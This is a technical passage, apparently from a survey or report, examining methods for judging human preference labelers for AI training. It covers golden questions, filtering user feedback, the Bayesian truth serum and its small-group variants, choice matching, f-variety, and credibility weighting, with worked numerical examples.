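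The flipped verdicts don't show whether inconsistent labelers are making mistakes or genuinely disagree. In simulated votes with five labelers per prompt, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. If the reported 18.6% flip rate counts only the 17 changes, the analysis covered about 91 prompts. If it counts both sets of changes, the analysis covered about 150, and filtering out inconsistent labelers flipped only about 11%. In either case, any filter that favors strict labelers will flip some close verdicts. In the study, demographics, politics and personality barely predicted inconsistency, but people can share a view about harm without sharing those traits. A better test would measure inconsistency on identical repeats and compare labelers who are equally strict on average.

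Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the objection that labelers were not paying attention. They reply that people who pass attention checks and answer clear items consistently are still inconsistent on other items, and that wording and content affect how often this happens. The kidney studies support this reply, since attentive people in those studies also changed their answers on hard choices.

The other objection is that a richer statistical model could account for the noise, for example by estimating a separate error rate for each labeler and item. They agree that such models exist, but argue that one noise term would lump together answers that need different remedies. A no-opinion answer contains no information about values, while an answer that depends on wording still contains some. This is a good reason to find out why answers change. They also argue that ordinary noise models handle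 one-sided errors badly. Their evidence for such errors is the 13-point gap, but a model that estimates each labeler's strictness could account for that gap whether it came from noise or values.

### Known-answer questions

Known-answer questions, also called golden questions, can catch some mistakes that repeated questions miss. A labeler who wrongly believes that vegetables supply plenty of vitamin B12 will give the same answer twice, but she will fail a known-answer question that tests this belief. Developers can also tie pay to the results.

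In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) analyze this arrangement with a principal-agent model, which economists use when an employer can't observe a worker's effort. The developer first announces a base payment and a bonus for passing a test. The labeler then decides how hard to work, weighing the chance of the bonus against the effort required. The developer sees only the answers to n known-answer questions and uses them to estimate the labeler's effort.

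The test's error rate would fall exponentially with the number of questions if the labeler's effort were fixed, but she adjusts her effort to the test. Suppose the bonus requires an estimated effort of at least 80%. With few questions, she might work at 95% to protect herself against bad luck. With many questions, she would pass almost every time at 95%, so she can drop to 83% and still usually pass. To keep her at 95%, the developer has to raise the threshold to just below 95%, where luck again affects whether she passes.

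As a result, the chance that a labeler working at the target level misses the bonus falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). If that chance were 10% with 25 questions, it would be about 4% with 100, whereas an exponential rate would bring it down to 0.01%. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that paying in proportion to the score works better than a single bonus as n grows. With proportional pay, the developer's loss from not observing effort falls in proportion to 1/n, and no other payment rule can make it fall faster.

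The theory suggests that the answers to test questions should be certain, and that the questions should look like the rest of the work so that labelers don't save their effort for them. Liu, Cai and colleagues choose as candidates the pairs on which a reward model's prediction is most confident, and suggest that experts then review them. On most of six preference datasets, the model agreed with the recorded labels on more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. The researchers recommend using between a few tens and a hundred questions, because labelers can learn to recognize a small set.

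The two criteria conflict because the most certain pairs are usually the easiest, so a labeler who skims may pass them and still do poor work on harder items. A confident reward model may also have learned only what most labelers prefer, which is why the expert review matters.

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested their questions on 90 people recruited through the survey platform Prolific. Each person chose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were test questions. Everyone received £1, plus £0.50 if they got both test questions right. Half the participants saw test questions that looked like the other pairs, and the other half saw the same test pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response.

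| Test questions | Accuracy on the other seven: passed the test | Accuracy on the other seven: failed the test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good and bad labelers slightly better, but the four-point difference between the gaps could easily be chance, because each version had only 45 participants and a single answer could change a person's accuracy by 14 points. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether passing predicts careful work on close or contested items.

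### Why contested items can't test labelers

A contested item has no right answer to test against. If careful people split 50/50, half of them will fail whichever answer the developer marks as correct, and so will half of the people who click at random. Liu, Cai and colleagues give the example of two similar accounts of the history of the bed, neither of which they see as clearly better.

Using the majority's answer as the key can penalize sincere disagreement more than random clicking. Suppose a developer tests labelers on ten contested items where 70% of careful labelers choose A because of a shared value. A labeler who holds the opposite value may fail all ten, while someone who clicks at random without reading the responses passes five on average. A bonus for matching the key would also give the dissenter a reason to report the majority's view instead of her own.

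The instructions can also determine whether an item is contested. In one pair from the Prolific experiment, a user asks how to avoid paying for copyrighted material. One response says there is no legal way, and the other mentions works in the public domain. Labelers would probably favor the first if told to choose the safer response, but should favor the second if told to choose the more accurate one. A developer therefore needs to write known-answer questions for a specific criterion and check the answer key again when the instructions change.

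### Judging feedback from ordinary users

Chatbot users sometimes see two responses to their own question and choose one. They know best what they wanted, but they have little reason to choose carefully. The developer can't easily test them, because users write their own prompts and won't judge responses to the same prompt twice on request.

*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes generating the two responses a user compares with different models, one stronger than the other. Careful users should choose the stronger model's response more than half the time, while random clickers will choose it half the time. If μ is the share of the population that prefers the stronger model's response, a user with attentiveness η, from 0 for a random clicker to 1 for a fully attentive user, chooses it with probability 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2). With μ at 0.74, a fully attentive user is expected to choose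 the stronger model's response in 37 of 50 comparisons, and a random clicker in 25. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across users and then ranks each user.

The developer needs a separate estimate of μ. If users choose the stronger model 60% of the time, all of them could be attentive with μ at 0.6, or only 20% could be attentive with μ at 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having experts label a few tens of comparisons.

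In a test with 400 simulated users, each making 50 choices, filtering kept the 80% who appeared most attentive. Training on their choices rather than everyone's raised the resulting model's win rate against the original model by 1 to 6 percentage points. Filtering made no difference when both responses came from the same model, because attentive and careless users then looked alike.

The simulated users all shared the same tastes, so the test couldn't show what happens to users with different tastes. A real user who likes short answers might sincerely prefer the weaker model's response in 35 of 50 comparisons. Someone choosing at random would pick it at least that often only about 0.3% of the time, so the choices are strong evidence of a real preference. But attentiveness in this statistical model can't be negative, so the algorithm would rank this user among the least attentive and discard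 their feedback.

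## The Bayesian truth serum: scoring answers against predictions

Known-answer questions can't be used to check a labeler on a contested item, and paying for agreement discourages dissent. In 2004, Dražen Prelec proposed a way around both problems in *Science*. His scoring rule, the Bayesian truth serum, compares the answers people give with the answers they predicted others would give. A labeler scores well for choosing an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted, even if only a minority chose it.

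### Two questions and two scores

Each labeler answers two questions about an item: which response is better, and what percentage of labelers will choose each response. Her choice earns an information score, and her percentages earn a prediction score:

information score = ln(actual share of her answer / average predicted share of her answer)

prediction score = sum over all answers of actual share × ln(her predicted share / actual share)

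total score = information score + α × prediction score

A labeler's information score is positive if her answer is more common than predicted and negative if less common. The average prediction is a geometric mean, so predictions of 10% and 40% average to 20%. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. The weight α can be any positive number. When it is 1, the group's scores add up to zero, so a developer who uses them to set pay would normally add a fixed fee. A labeler who predicts 0% for an answer that somebody chooses gets a score of minus infinity, which developers can avoid by not accepting predictions of exactly 0% or 100%.

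The mathematics rests on five assumptions, most of which Prelec (2019), in *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research*, sets out on a single slide:

- The group is so large that one person's answer doesn't change the shares. Strictly, the proof needs an infinite group.
- Labelers have a common prior about how opinions might be distributed. The developer doesn't need to know what it is.
- Once the actual distribution of opinions is known, one labeler's opinion carries no further information about another's.
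- Two labelers have the same posterior if and only if they have the same opinion.
- Labelers care only about their expected score.

The fourth assumption is a strong one for preference labels. In the vegan example, one labeler chose response B for its headings and another chose it on principle. They gave the same answer but may expect quite different numbers of people to agree with them. The assumption of a common prior is also doubtful on contested questions, where people from different communities may start from different beliefs.

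### Why a minority answer can pay

Suppose labelers know that either 10% or 40% of people prefer response B, and consider the two equally likely. Before reading the responses, they all expect B's share to be 25%. A labeler who then finds she prefers B takes her preference as evidence that B is popular. She raises the probability of the 40% case from 0.5 to 0.8, because 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and predicts a share of 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. A labeler who prefers A lowers the probability of the 40% case to 0.4 and predicts 22%.

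Both kinds of labeler therefore think that others underestimate how common their view is. The B-holder estimates B's share at 34% and knows that A-holders will say 22%, while the A-holder estimates A's share at 78% and knows that B-holders will say 66%. Each expects her own answer to be more common than the group predicts, and the information score rewards answers that are.

If everyone is honest, the scores are as follows, with α at 1.

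| | If 40% prefer B | If 10% prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction for B | 26.2% | 23.0% |
| Average prediction for A | 73.0% | 76.7% |
| Information score for answering B | +0.42 | −0.83 |
| Information score for answering A | −0.20 | +0.16 |
| Prediction score for predicting 34% B | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| Prediction score for predicting 22% B | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| Total for a B-holder | +0.42 | −0.99 |
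| Total for an A-holder | −0.28 | +0.11 |

The B-holder doesn't know which column applies, but she gives the left one a probability of 0.8. She expects an information score of 0.8 × 0.42 − 0.2 × 0.83 = +0.17 for answering B, and −0.12 for answering A. She therefore expects to score higher by reporting her dissent, even though she is sure she is in the minority. If the developer instead paid a dollar for matching a random labeler, she would expect 34 cents for answering B and 66 cents for A. The A-holder also expects to score higher by answering honestly, with +0.02 for A and −0.33 for B.

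### The theorem

Prelec proved three things about the rule under these assumptions:

1. Honest answers and honest predictions form a truthful equilibrium.
2. The average information score is at least as high in this equilibrium as in any other.
3. When α is 1, an honest labeler's total score equals the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual distribution of opinions, plus a constant that is the same for everyone on that item.

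Predictions are the easy part of the first result. The prediction score is a proper scoring rule, and a single labeler can't influence the outcome. For answers, compare a labeler with one honest peer who holds opinion m. If the labeler gives answer k, Bayes' rule implies that

actual share of k / peer's prediction for k = P(actual distribution | opinions k and m) / P(actual distribution | opinion m)

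Her answer affects only the numerator on the right, so choosing an answer amounts to submitting the forecast of the distribution that someone who knew of one opinion k and one opinion m would make. If the peer is an A-holder, answering B submits a 73% probability for the 40% case, and answering A submits 31%. A B-holder who learned the peer's opinion would believe 73%. The logarithm of a stated probability is a proper score, so she expects the highest score from submitting her real belief, which she does by answering B. The same argument works for every possible peer, and the information score is the average over all of them.

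*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) gives a short proof of the second result. It shows that the average information score equals the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the actual shares help in guessing a labeler's answer once another labeler's opinion is known. This is 0.056 in the example, and labelers who randomize their answers or lump opinions together can only reduce it. If they all click the first response, its actual and predicted shares are both 100%, so everyone's information score is ln 1 = 0, whereas payment for matching would give them the maximum.

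When α is 1, this advantage disappears from the total score, which always averages zero. Kong and Schoenebeck therefore give the information score more weight than the prediction score, which makes honesty the equilibrium with the highest total pay. They also prove that no rule of this kind can pay honest labelers strictly more than labelers who systematically relabel their answers. If all labelers swap A and B in both their answers and their predictions, the developer sees exactly what an honest group with the opposite preferences would produce. Labelers have little reason to coordinate on this, since it takes as much effort as honesty and pays no more.

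### Separating careful labelers from random clickers

An honest labeler averages +0.06 per item in information score in the example, and someone who flips a coin averages −0.11. Scores on single items vary much more than this, with standard deviations of about 0.30 for the honest labeler and 0.47 for the clicker. To separate the two with a 5% chance of error each way, a developer needs about

(1.645 × (0.47 + 0.30) / 0.167)² ≈ 57 items

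where 0.167 is the gap between the averages and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail. The developer would put the cutoff at an average score of about −0.01. The items have to be independent, and nearly all the other labelers have to be honest.

A lazy labeler can do better than flipping a coin by always clicking the answer she expects to be more popular, here A. She then averages −0.02, and the developer needs about 112 items to detect her. The prediction score does little to help detect her, because if she enters 25% for B every time without reading anything, she averages −0.063 on predictions, compared with −0.056 for an honest labeler.

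People who read the item but have no opinion are in the same position. They still expect B's share to be 25%, so they expect a score of −0.02 for answering A and −0.20 for answering B, and their best choice is the usual majority answer. Someone without an opinion can never expect a positive information score, because any answer she gives amounts to a forecast she doesn't believe, while an honest labeler with an opinion always expects a positive score. A developer who paid for information scores alone and gave zero for abstaining would give people without opinions a reason to abstain.

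If many labelers have no opinion, the shares become unreliable. Prelec considers "noise respondents" who answer at the rates everyone expected beforehand instead of consulting their own opinion. If a fifth of labelers did this in the example, a true share of 40% would appear as 37%, and one of 10% as 13%. Giving more weight to labelers with high scores moves the estimate back toward the truth, but Prelec warns that weighting them heavily overshoots it.

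The theorem also assumes that forming an opinion takes no effort. In the example, a labeler who reads the item instead of always entering A and 25% gains about 0.08 points across both scores. If the effort of reading carefully is worth 50 cents to her, she will do it only if a point pays more than about $6.

### Why the score doesn't detect mistakes

Suppose a labeler misreads the prompt and sincerely prefers A, although she would choose B if she read it again. She answers A, predicts 22% for B, and gets the same score as someone who understood the prompt and prefers A. Someone who prefers A because of a false belief also gets that score, because the rule doesn't measure whether an opinion is correct.

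Mistakes affect the score only if they weaken the connection between a labeler's answers and everyone else's, and the effect is small. A labeler who clicks the wrong button on 10% of items averages +0.02 instead of +0.06, and a developer would need about 1,000 items to distinguish her from a labeler who never misclicks. Shared mistakes don't weaken the connection. If every labeler thought the form asked for the worse response and assumed the others did too, this would be the systematic relabeling that Kong and Schoenebeck describe, and every score would stay the same.

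### What a high score measures

By the third part of the theorem, the total scores rank labelers by how much probability they had given to the actual share of people who prefer B. In the example, if that share is 40%, B-holders had given it a probability of 0.8 and A-holders 0.4. B-holders therefore score higher by ln(0.8/0.4) = 0.69, which is the difference between +0.42 and −0.28 in the table, apart from rounding. If the share is only 10%, A-holders score higher by ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10.

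The ranking measures how well a labeler's opinion helped her predict the opinions of others. For a single item in this example, it shows only which opinion was more common than people initially expected. A developer who discarded the lowest-scoring labelers on one contested item would discard everyone on one side of it.

Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities*, examine when this kind of score indicates expertise. In an election poll or a product survey, the researcher wants to know the distribution of opinions, so a person who gave the actual distribution a high probability is a good expert. But when researchers ask economists whether inflation will exceed a certain level, those who best predict their colleagues' answers aren't necessarily the best at predicting inflation. Preference labels can be of either kind. A high score on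 a question of taste reflects knowledge of other people's tastes, while on a medical question it may only reflect knowledge of a common error. If the distribution of answers is enough to reveal the correct answer, the scores do rank people by the probability they gave to the truth, and the surprisingly popular rule builds on this.

The same paper explains why the formula uses logarithms. It considers rules that work without knowledge of the common prior and under which an honest labeler's beliefs affect her pay only through the probability she gave to the distribution that actually occurred. All such rules rank people in the same order, because if a labeler who gave the actual distribution a higher probability earned less, she would do better to imitate someone who gave it a lower one. With at least three possible distributions and some technical conditions on how pay varies with other people's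 beliefs, pay must be logarithmic. A developer who only wants honest answers and doesn't need a ranking has many more rules to choose from.

### Versions for small groups

Preference datasets rarely have many labelers per item; MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have only three to five. Prelec also published a formula for finite groups, but it makes honesty the best choice only if the group is large enough. Witkowski and Parkes point out in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (2014) that the required size depends on the labelers' prior, which the developer doesn't know.

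The finite formula compares a labeler with each of the others. It calculates the shares from everyone outside the pair, after adding one imaginary vote for each answer to avoid shares of zero. With three labelers, only one real vote remains, so B's share is either 1/3 or 2/3. In the running example, the person who cast that vote predicted 22% or 34% for B, respectively. B therefore always appears more common than predicted, and a labeler whose honest answer is A expects to score +0.47 per comparison for answering B and −0.27 for answering A. Witkowski and Parkes give a different example, in which a labeler expects a total of −0.45 from honesty and +0.30 from lying.

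The large-group formula also favors rare answers when it is used in a small group. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the truth serum as a training reward for a language model, applies the formula to groups of 64 responses and notes that each response then counts toward its own share. If 6 of the other 63 answers are B, one more B raises B's share from 9.5% to 10.9% and adds 0.14 to its own information score, while one more A adds almost nothing to A's score.

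Witkowski and Parkes designed a version that works with three or more labelers. To score a labeler's answer, the developer does the following:

1. Take a second labeler's prediction of B's share, y.
2. Move it up by the smaller of y and 1 − y if the labeler being scored answered B, and down by the same amount if she answered A.
3. Treat the result as a forecast that a third labeler will answer B, and score it with the quadratic rule, which gives 2q − q² if a forecast q comes true and 1 − q² if it doesn't.

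The labeler's own prediction gets a separate quadratic score against the third labeler's answer. Under the quadratic rule, a forecast's expected loss is the square of its distance from the forecaster's real belief, so she wants her answer to move the second labeler's prediction as close to her own belief as possible. Suppose a B-holder's second labeler is an A-holder who predicted 22% for B. Answering B moves this to 44%, and answering A moves it to 0%. If she knew the second labeler's opinion, she would believe 32%, which is closer to 44%. Averaging over both opinions the second labeler could hold, she expects 0.74 for answering B and 0.66 for answering A. An A-holder expects 0.78 for answering honestly and 0.75 for lying.

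Scores in this version are always between 0 and 2, which makes budgeting easy. But it handles only two possible answers, so it doesn't work for a form with a tie option.

*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) presents a scoring rule that works with any number of possible answers and as few as two labelers. A labeler earns 1 divided by the share her peer predicted for her answer if the peer gave the same answer, and nothing otherwise. In the example, a match on B earns 1/0.34 = 2.94 and a match on A earns 1/0.78 = 1.28. The higher payment for B exactly offsets the lower chance of a match, so both kinds of honest labeler expect to earn 1. A labeler whose honest answer is B expects 0.85 if she answers A, and one whose honest answer is A expects 0.65 if she answers B. Payments have no upper limit because they grow as the peer's predicted share approaches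 zero.

This version also requires that people who hold an opinion predict a higher share for it than people with any other opinion do. This follows from the assumptions above when there are two possible answers, but it can fail when there are more. For example, labelers who think A is much better might take their own strong view as a sign that most people find A slightly better. They could then predict more "slightly better" votes than the labelers who chose that answer do. Radanovic and Faltings prove that some condition is unavoidable, because with three or more answers, no rule that scores answers and predictions separately can make honesty an equilibrium for every possible set of beliefs. They also warn that comparing reports makes no sense if people interpret the question differently, as labelers may do with a word like "helpful".

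A later rule by the same researchers, from *Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2014), removes this condition and still works for small groups. It penalizes labelers who give the same answer but make different predictions, which would include the two B-voters in the vegan example if their different reasons led them to different predictions.

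### Choice matching

Choice matching is a simpler alternative that Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Honesty via Choice-Matching*. Labelers again give an answer and a prediction, but the answer has no score of its own. Instead, it determines whose predictions a labeler shares in:

score = λ × her own prediction score + (1 − λ) × average prediction score of the others who gave her answer

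Here λ is a weight between 0 and 1. A B-holder thinks 34% is the best prediction for B and expects the other B-holders to predict the same. She therefore wants her score to depend on their predictions rather than the A-holders', and it will if she answers B. With a large group and the prediction score from the original rule, she expects the shared part of her score to be −0.04 if she answers B and −0.08 if she answers A.

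A developer can explain this rule in a sentence or two, and it works with any proper scoring rule. It also requires fewer predictions, because most labelers can skip the prediction and receive the average score of the people who gave the same answer. Some labelers must still make predictions, but four are enough when there are two possible answers.

One drawback is that a labeler earns nothing on an item if any answer has no votes from the other labelers. Without this provision, everyone could safely give the same answer. In the running example, a labeler would earn nothing about half the time with four labelers per item, and about a fifth of the time with ten. The rule also fails if labelers think that people on the other side predict better. Cvitanić and colleagues give the example of an occupation survey in which a respondent might claim to be a labor economist to share in the economists'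 accurate predictions. The predictions of labelers with the same opinion have to be closer to each other than to those of the other side, though they don't have to be identical.

The rules also differ in how quickly their scores reveal random clicking. The last column below shows this for the running example, using the same 5% error rates and only the part of the score that depends on the answer.

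| Rule | Labelers needed per item | Possible answers | Main drawback | Items needed to catch a random clicker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original truth serum | Very many | Any number | Can reward lying in small groups | 57 |
| Witkowski and Parkes | 3 | Two | No tie option | 3,400 |
| Radanovic and Faltings (2013) | 2 | Any number | Extra condition on beliefs, no limit on payments | 390 |
| Choice matching | Number of answers + 2 | Any number | Pays nothing if an answer is missing | 69 |

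The figures for the original rule and choice matching assume a very large group. Those for the other two assume the smallest group each allows, so a labeler's score on each item depends on only one or two other people. Rules for small groups can therefore give labelers a good reason to be honest, even though the scores are weak evidence of whether any one labeler was honest.

Choice matching can also replace the prediction with another task, as long as people with different opinions would do that task differently. In one example from Cvitanić and colleagues, a company asks people to rate a trial product and choose a gift from a list of existing products. Each person receives either the gift she chose or one chosen by somebody who gave the same rating. This gives her a reason to rate honestly if she expects people who share her view of the trial product to share her taste in gifts. *Choice-matching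 for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences* (2026) describes a field test of choice matching in a survey about a public good.

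## Telling real division from random answering

The truth serum is a way to reward labelers for honesty using their answers to two questions: which response is better, and how will others answer? Chen, Kong and Lu use the same two questions to find out whether a group had any opinions at all. Their method gives one number for the whole group, which depends on whether the people who chose A and the people who chose B make different predictions about how everyone else will answer.

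### The f-variety

Chen and colleagues call a group uninformative if its members' predictions don't depend on their choices. Labelers who click at random should form such a group, because those who pick A have no reason to predict differently from those who pick B.

The f-variety measures how far a group's answers are from random selection. The f stands for a convex function that sets how the distance is calculated, so there is a whole family of measures. The simplest uses total variation, which adds up the differences between two distributions and halves the sum. On an evenly split vote it comes to:

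f-variety = ½ × sum over all predictions of |share who chose A and made that prediction − share who chose B and made it|

Suppose half the group chooses A and predicts 60% for A, while the other half chooses B and predicts 40% for A. Among those who predicted 60%, the share of the whole group that chose A is 0.5 and the share that chose B is 0, a difference of 0.5. The difference for the 40% prediction is also 0.5. Half the sum of the two differences is 0.5, the highest value possible with two answers.

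| A group of 100 that votes 50/50 | Predictions for A | f-variety |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has an opinion | A-choosers 60%, B-choosers 40% | 0.5 |
| Everyone clicks at random | 50% from everyone | 0 |
| Half have opinions and half click at random | 25 A-choosers 60%, 25 B-choosers 40%, the rest 50% | 0.25 |
| Everyone has an opinion, but half on each side have no idea what others think | 25 A-choosers 60%, 25 B-choosers 40%, the rest 50% | 0.25 |

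Sincere people who can't guess what others think hand in the same forms as people who answered at random, so no measure based on these two questions could tell them apart.

Chen and colleagues prove two properties of the measure. The first, separation, is that the measure is zero for an uninformative group and positive for an informative one, even if both voted 50/50. The sum in the formula above is zero only if equal numbers of A-choosers and B-choosers made each prediction. The second, monotonicity, is that the measure falls as the share of random clickers grows. Random clickers add about as many A-choosers as B-choosers to each prediction, so they cancel out of the differences. If a fraction r of the group clicks at random, the total-variation form is 1 − r times its value for everyone else.

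Other choices of f also give a measure that falls when some labelers click at random, because convexity keeps the value for a mixed group at or below the weighted average of its parts. But with these choices, how far it falls depends on what the random clickers predict. A logarithmic version gives 0.69 for the first group in the table. If half the group clicks at random, that drops to 0.35 when the clickers all predict 50%, and to 0.13 when they split evenly between 60% and 40%. The total-variation form gives 0.25 in both cases.

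Ordinary mutual information, the standard measure of dependence between two quantities, is an unreliable alternative to the formula above because it can rise when random clickers join. Suppose 100 careful people all choose A and predict 90% for it. The mutual information between their choices and predictions is zero because their choices don't vary. If 100 random clickers who predict 50% join them, it rises to 0.22, because everyone who predicted 90% chose A while the people who predicted 50% are split. Mutual information compares a group with its own overall vote shares, which the clickers changed. The formula above always compares the group with coin flips, and it falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in this example.

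A drawback of that fixed comparison is that the formula gives 0.5 if everyone clicks whichever response appears first and A always appears first. Developers can avoid this by randomizing the order of the responses, so that people with this habit choose A half the time.

### Whether real predictions follow choices

Psychologists have long known that people see their own choices as relatively common. In *The “False Consensus Effect”*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) gave each of 320 Stanford students one of four short stories that ended in a choice. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each option and then stated their own choice.

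| Choice | Share who made it | Average prediction by those who made it | Average prediction by the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a release for a supermarket commercial | 66% | 76% | 57% |
| Write individual papers instead of group papers | 80% | 67% | 46% |
| Pay a speeding fine instead of contesting it | 46% | 72% | 52% |
| Vote for a cutback in the space program | 40% | 48% | 39% |

In all four stories, predictions depended on choices, even where both sides were wrong about the majority, as with the speeding fine. The gap is less reliable on other kinds of question. In a second study, 80 students classified themselves on 34 traits, habits and expectations. The gap went in the expected direction on 32, but was statistically significant on only 17, even by a lenient test.

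Strength of opinion also matters. *Exploring motivated reasoning in polarization over the unfolding 2023 judicial reform* surveyed 498 Israeli Jews about their government's plan to change the courts, which divided them almost evenly. Supporters estimated that 51% of Israelis backed the plan and 32% opposed it, while opponents estimated that 31% backed it and 54% opposed it. This pattern was clear only among people with strong views. Among those with moderate or neutral views, the two camps' predictions did not differ significantly. The study may have missed a small difference, but a developer who used the f-variety on such people could easily mistake mild, sincere preferences for random clicking.

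### How many answers it takes

The value of 0.5 in the example requires everyone on the same side to make the same prediction, but real predictions vary widely. In the speeding-fine story, the test statistic that Ross and colleagues report implies that individual predictions had a standard deviation of about 25 points, while the gap between the two sides was 20 points. If predictions follow a bell curve with that spread, a sincerely divided group has an f-variety of only about 0.16.

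Random clickers also score above zero by chance. If predictions fall evenly into ten bands, a group of 100 random clickers will average 0.12, because their A and B answers don't split evenly within every band. A sincerely divided group of 100 will average 0.19, but single groups vary enough that a developer would often confuse the two. With 400 people, the averages are 0.06 and 0.16, and a developer would rarely confuse them. The method therefore needs hundreds of answers per item, and MultiPref has four.

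Asking labelers the same question twice takes far fewer people than asking them for predictions. If ten labelers are sincerely divided and never switch, each will repeat their first answer, while ten people clicking at random will all do so only about once in a thousand tries. Asking for predictions makes sense when a developer can't bring labelers back, or when the labelers would remember their first answers.

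Letting people abstain requires even less data if the aim is to find those with no opinion. Saravanan and colleagues calculate how much data would guarantee the right decision between cleaning up noise, personalizing and asking further questions. Their guarantee requires 16 times as many repeated pairs as answers collected with an abstain option, because a developer can count abstentions directly but has to infer persistent disagreement from two sets of answers. Choosing among all three responses requires both kinds of data.

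### The surveys of sports and comedy

Chen and colleagues tested the f-variety in two surveys, one asking people to compare athletes and the other stand-up comedians. The surveys had 656 and 632 respondents and 15 questions. Nobody can check directly who had a real opinion, so the researchers compared groups that should differ. People who often watch sports should have more real opinions about athletes than people who don't. The f-variety was higher for the frequent watchers on 6 of 7 questions, while a baseline measure was higher on 4 of 7. The researchers report that the f-variety also did better than the baseline in the comedian survey.

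The sports result is encouraging but weak. Ranking the two groups by coin flip would get at least 6 of 7 questions right about 6% of the time, and the f-variety beat the baseline by only two questions. Frequent watchers may also differ from other people in ways unrelated to having opinions. They probably talk about athletes with friends who support the same ones, which could tie their predictions more closely to their choices. *Conservative bias, selective political exposure and truly false consensus beliefs* found a similar effect in German attitudes toward political asylum. People whose sources of information mostly confirmed their views overestimated how much others agreed with them by 0.73 standard deviations more than people with mixed sources did. A developer who compares two pools of labelers may therefore be measuring how like-minded the labelers' friends are.

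### What a high value can hide

A high f-variety shows that labelers' choices and predictions are related, but misunderstandings can also cause this. In the vegan example, some labelers might choose response B because they think vegetables supply plenty of vitamin B12. They would probably expect many other people to think so, and would therefore predict more votes for B than labelers who know better would. This would raise the f-variety even though the disagreement comes from a factual error.

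Unclear instructions have the same effect. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) found that people's predictions of others' choices favored their own choices most on questions that left the most room for interpretation. This bias was larger when people were given a general version of a question than when they were given a specific one. People who chose differently had also interpreted the options differently, and people led to interpret them the same way tended to choose the same option. Labelers who split over the word "helpful" may therefore produce a higher f-variety than labelers who agree on its meaning but differ in taste. A developer who gets a high value should clarify the instructions and ask again before concluding that labelers' values differ.

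The f-variety also can't identify which labels to discard, because a labeler who chose A and predicted 60% might have an opinion or might have clicked at random. The two can be distinguished only by the pattern across the group. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) removes individual noisy labels with a statistical model that uses labelers' backgrounds instead of their predictions, and keeps systematic disagreement between subpopulations. On synthetic data with such disagreement, it recovered the true labels better than traditional ways of merging labels.

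### Picking out credible individuals

Radas and Prelec (2019), in *Whose data can we trust*, use predictions to judge individual respondents. They studied surveys that ask people whether they would buy a new product, where some respondents don't understand the product or don't pay attention. Their method asks each person what percentage of others would buy it, and treats those who predict best, as measured by the truth serum's prediction score, as credible.

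The argument assumes that the product is either good or bad and that only credible people can tell which. Suppose 60% of respondents are credible, and that 70% of them would buy a good product and 10% a bad one. The other 40% can't judge the product and say yes 40% of the time in either case. If the product is good, the share of yes answers is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%. If it is bad, the share is 22%. Credible people know these figures and know that the product is good, so they predict exactly 58% and get a perfect score of zero. The others consider both cases equally likely, so they predict the average, 40%, and score −0.07. A researcher who keeps only the best predictors gets a purchase rate of 70%, the rate among people who understood the product.

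Real scores don't separate cleanly into two groups, so Radas and Prelec fitted two overlapping curves to them. They used the curves to estimate each person's probability of being credible, then weighted that person's answers by it. They tried three curve shapes in each of three experiments on the crowd-work site MTurk, and promised a bonus to the best predictors.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
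|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 166 | 200 | 500 |
| Products | 9, each at three prices | 6 | 5 |
| Outcome | Others' decisions to enter a lottery and buy if they won | Respondents' own purchases | Respondents' own purchases |
| Average error before correction | 12 points | 34 points | 40 points |
| Average error after correction | 11–12 points | 21–26 points | 31–33 points |

The first experiment showed no significant improvement. Radas and Prelec suggest that people entered the lottery too readily because they were unlikely to win and so unlikely to have to pay. The other two experiments, taken together, showed a significant improvement with all three curves.

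The corrected figures were still far above actual sales. On average, 42% of respondents said they would buy a product and 5% bought it. The correction lowered the estimate to 32–34%. Some people didn't buy because they would have had to write a check or give a shipping address. The estimates also depended on the group and the type of curve. Two groups of 250 people saw the same USB drive, and 44% of one group and 43% of the other said they would buy it. One type of curve corrected these figures to 28% and 40%. In both groups, 2% bought it.

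These experiments are also an easy test, because stated intentions exceeded purchases for every product, by 21 to 51 points. Any method that lowered the stated figures would have reduced the error, whether or not it identified careful people. Radas and Prelec acknowledge that they didn't directly verify whether the people they identified as credible were better informed or more attentive.

The method may also select people for being in the majority. In the first experiment, the correction based on normal curves lowered the estimate in all 16 cases where fewer than half of respondents wanted the product, and raised it in four of the six cases where at least 65% did. The theory predicts this pattern, since people who can recognize a good product are more likely to buy it. But the same pattern would appear if people in the majority found it easier to predict the majority's answer.

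The Stanford stories suggest that people in the majority often predict the split more accurately than dissenters do. On the term-paper question, 80% of students chose individual papers. Those students underestimated that share by 13 points on average, while students who chose group papers underestimated it by 34. The larger side's average prediction was also closer in two of the other three stories, and about equally close in the third. A developer who kept only the best predictors on the term-paper question would probably have discarded a larger share of the dissenters than of the majority, though nothing suggests that the dissenters had read the story less carefully.

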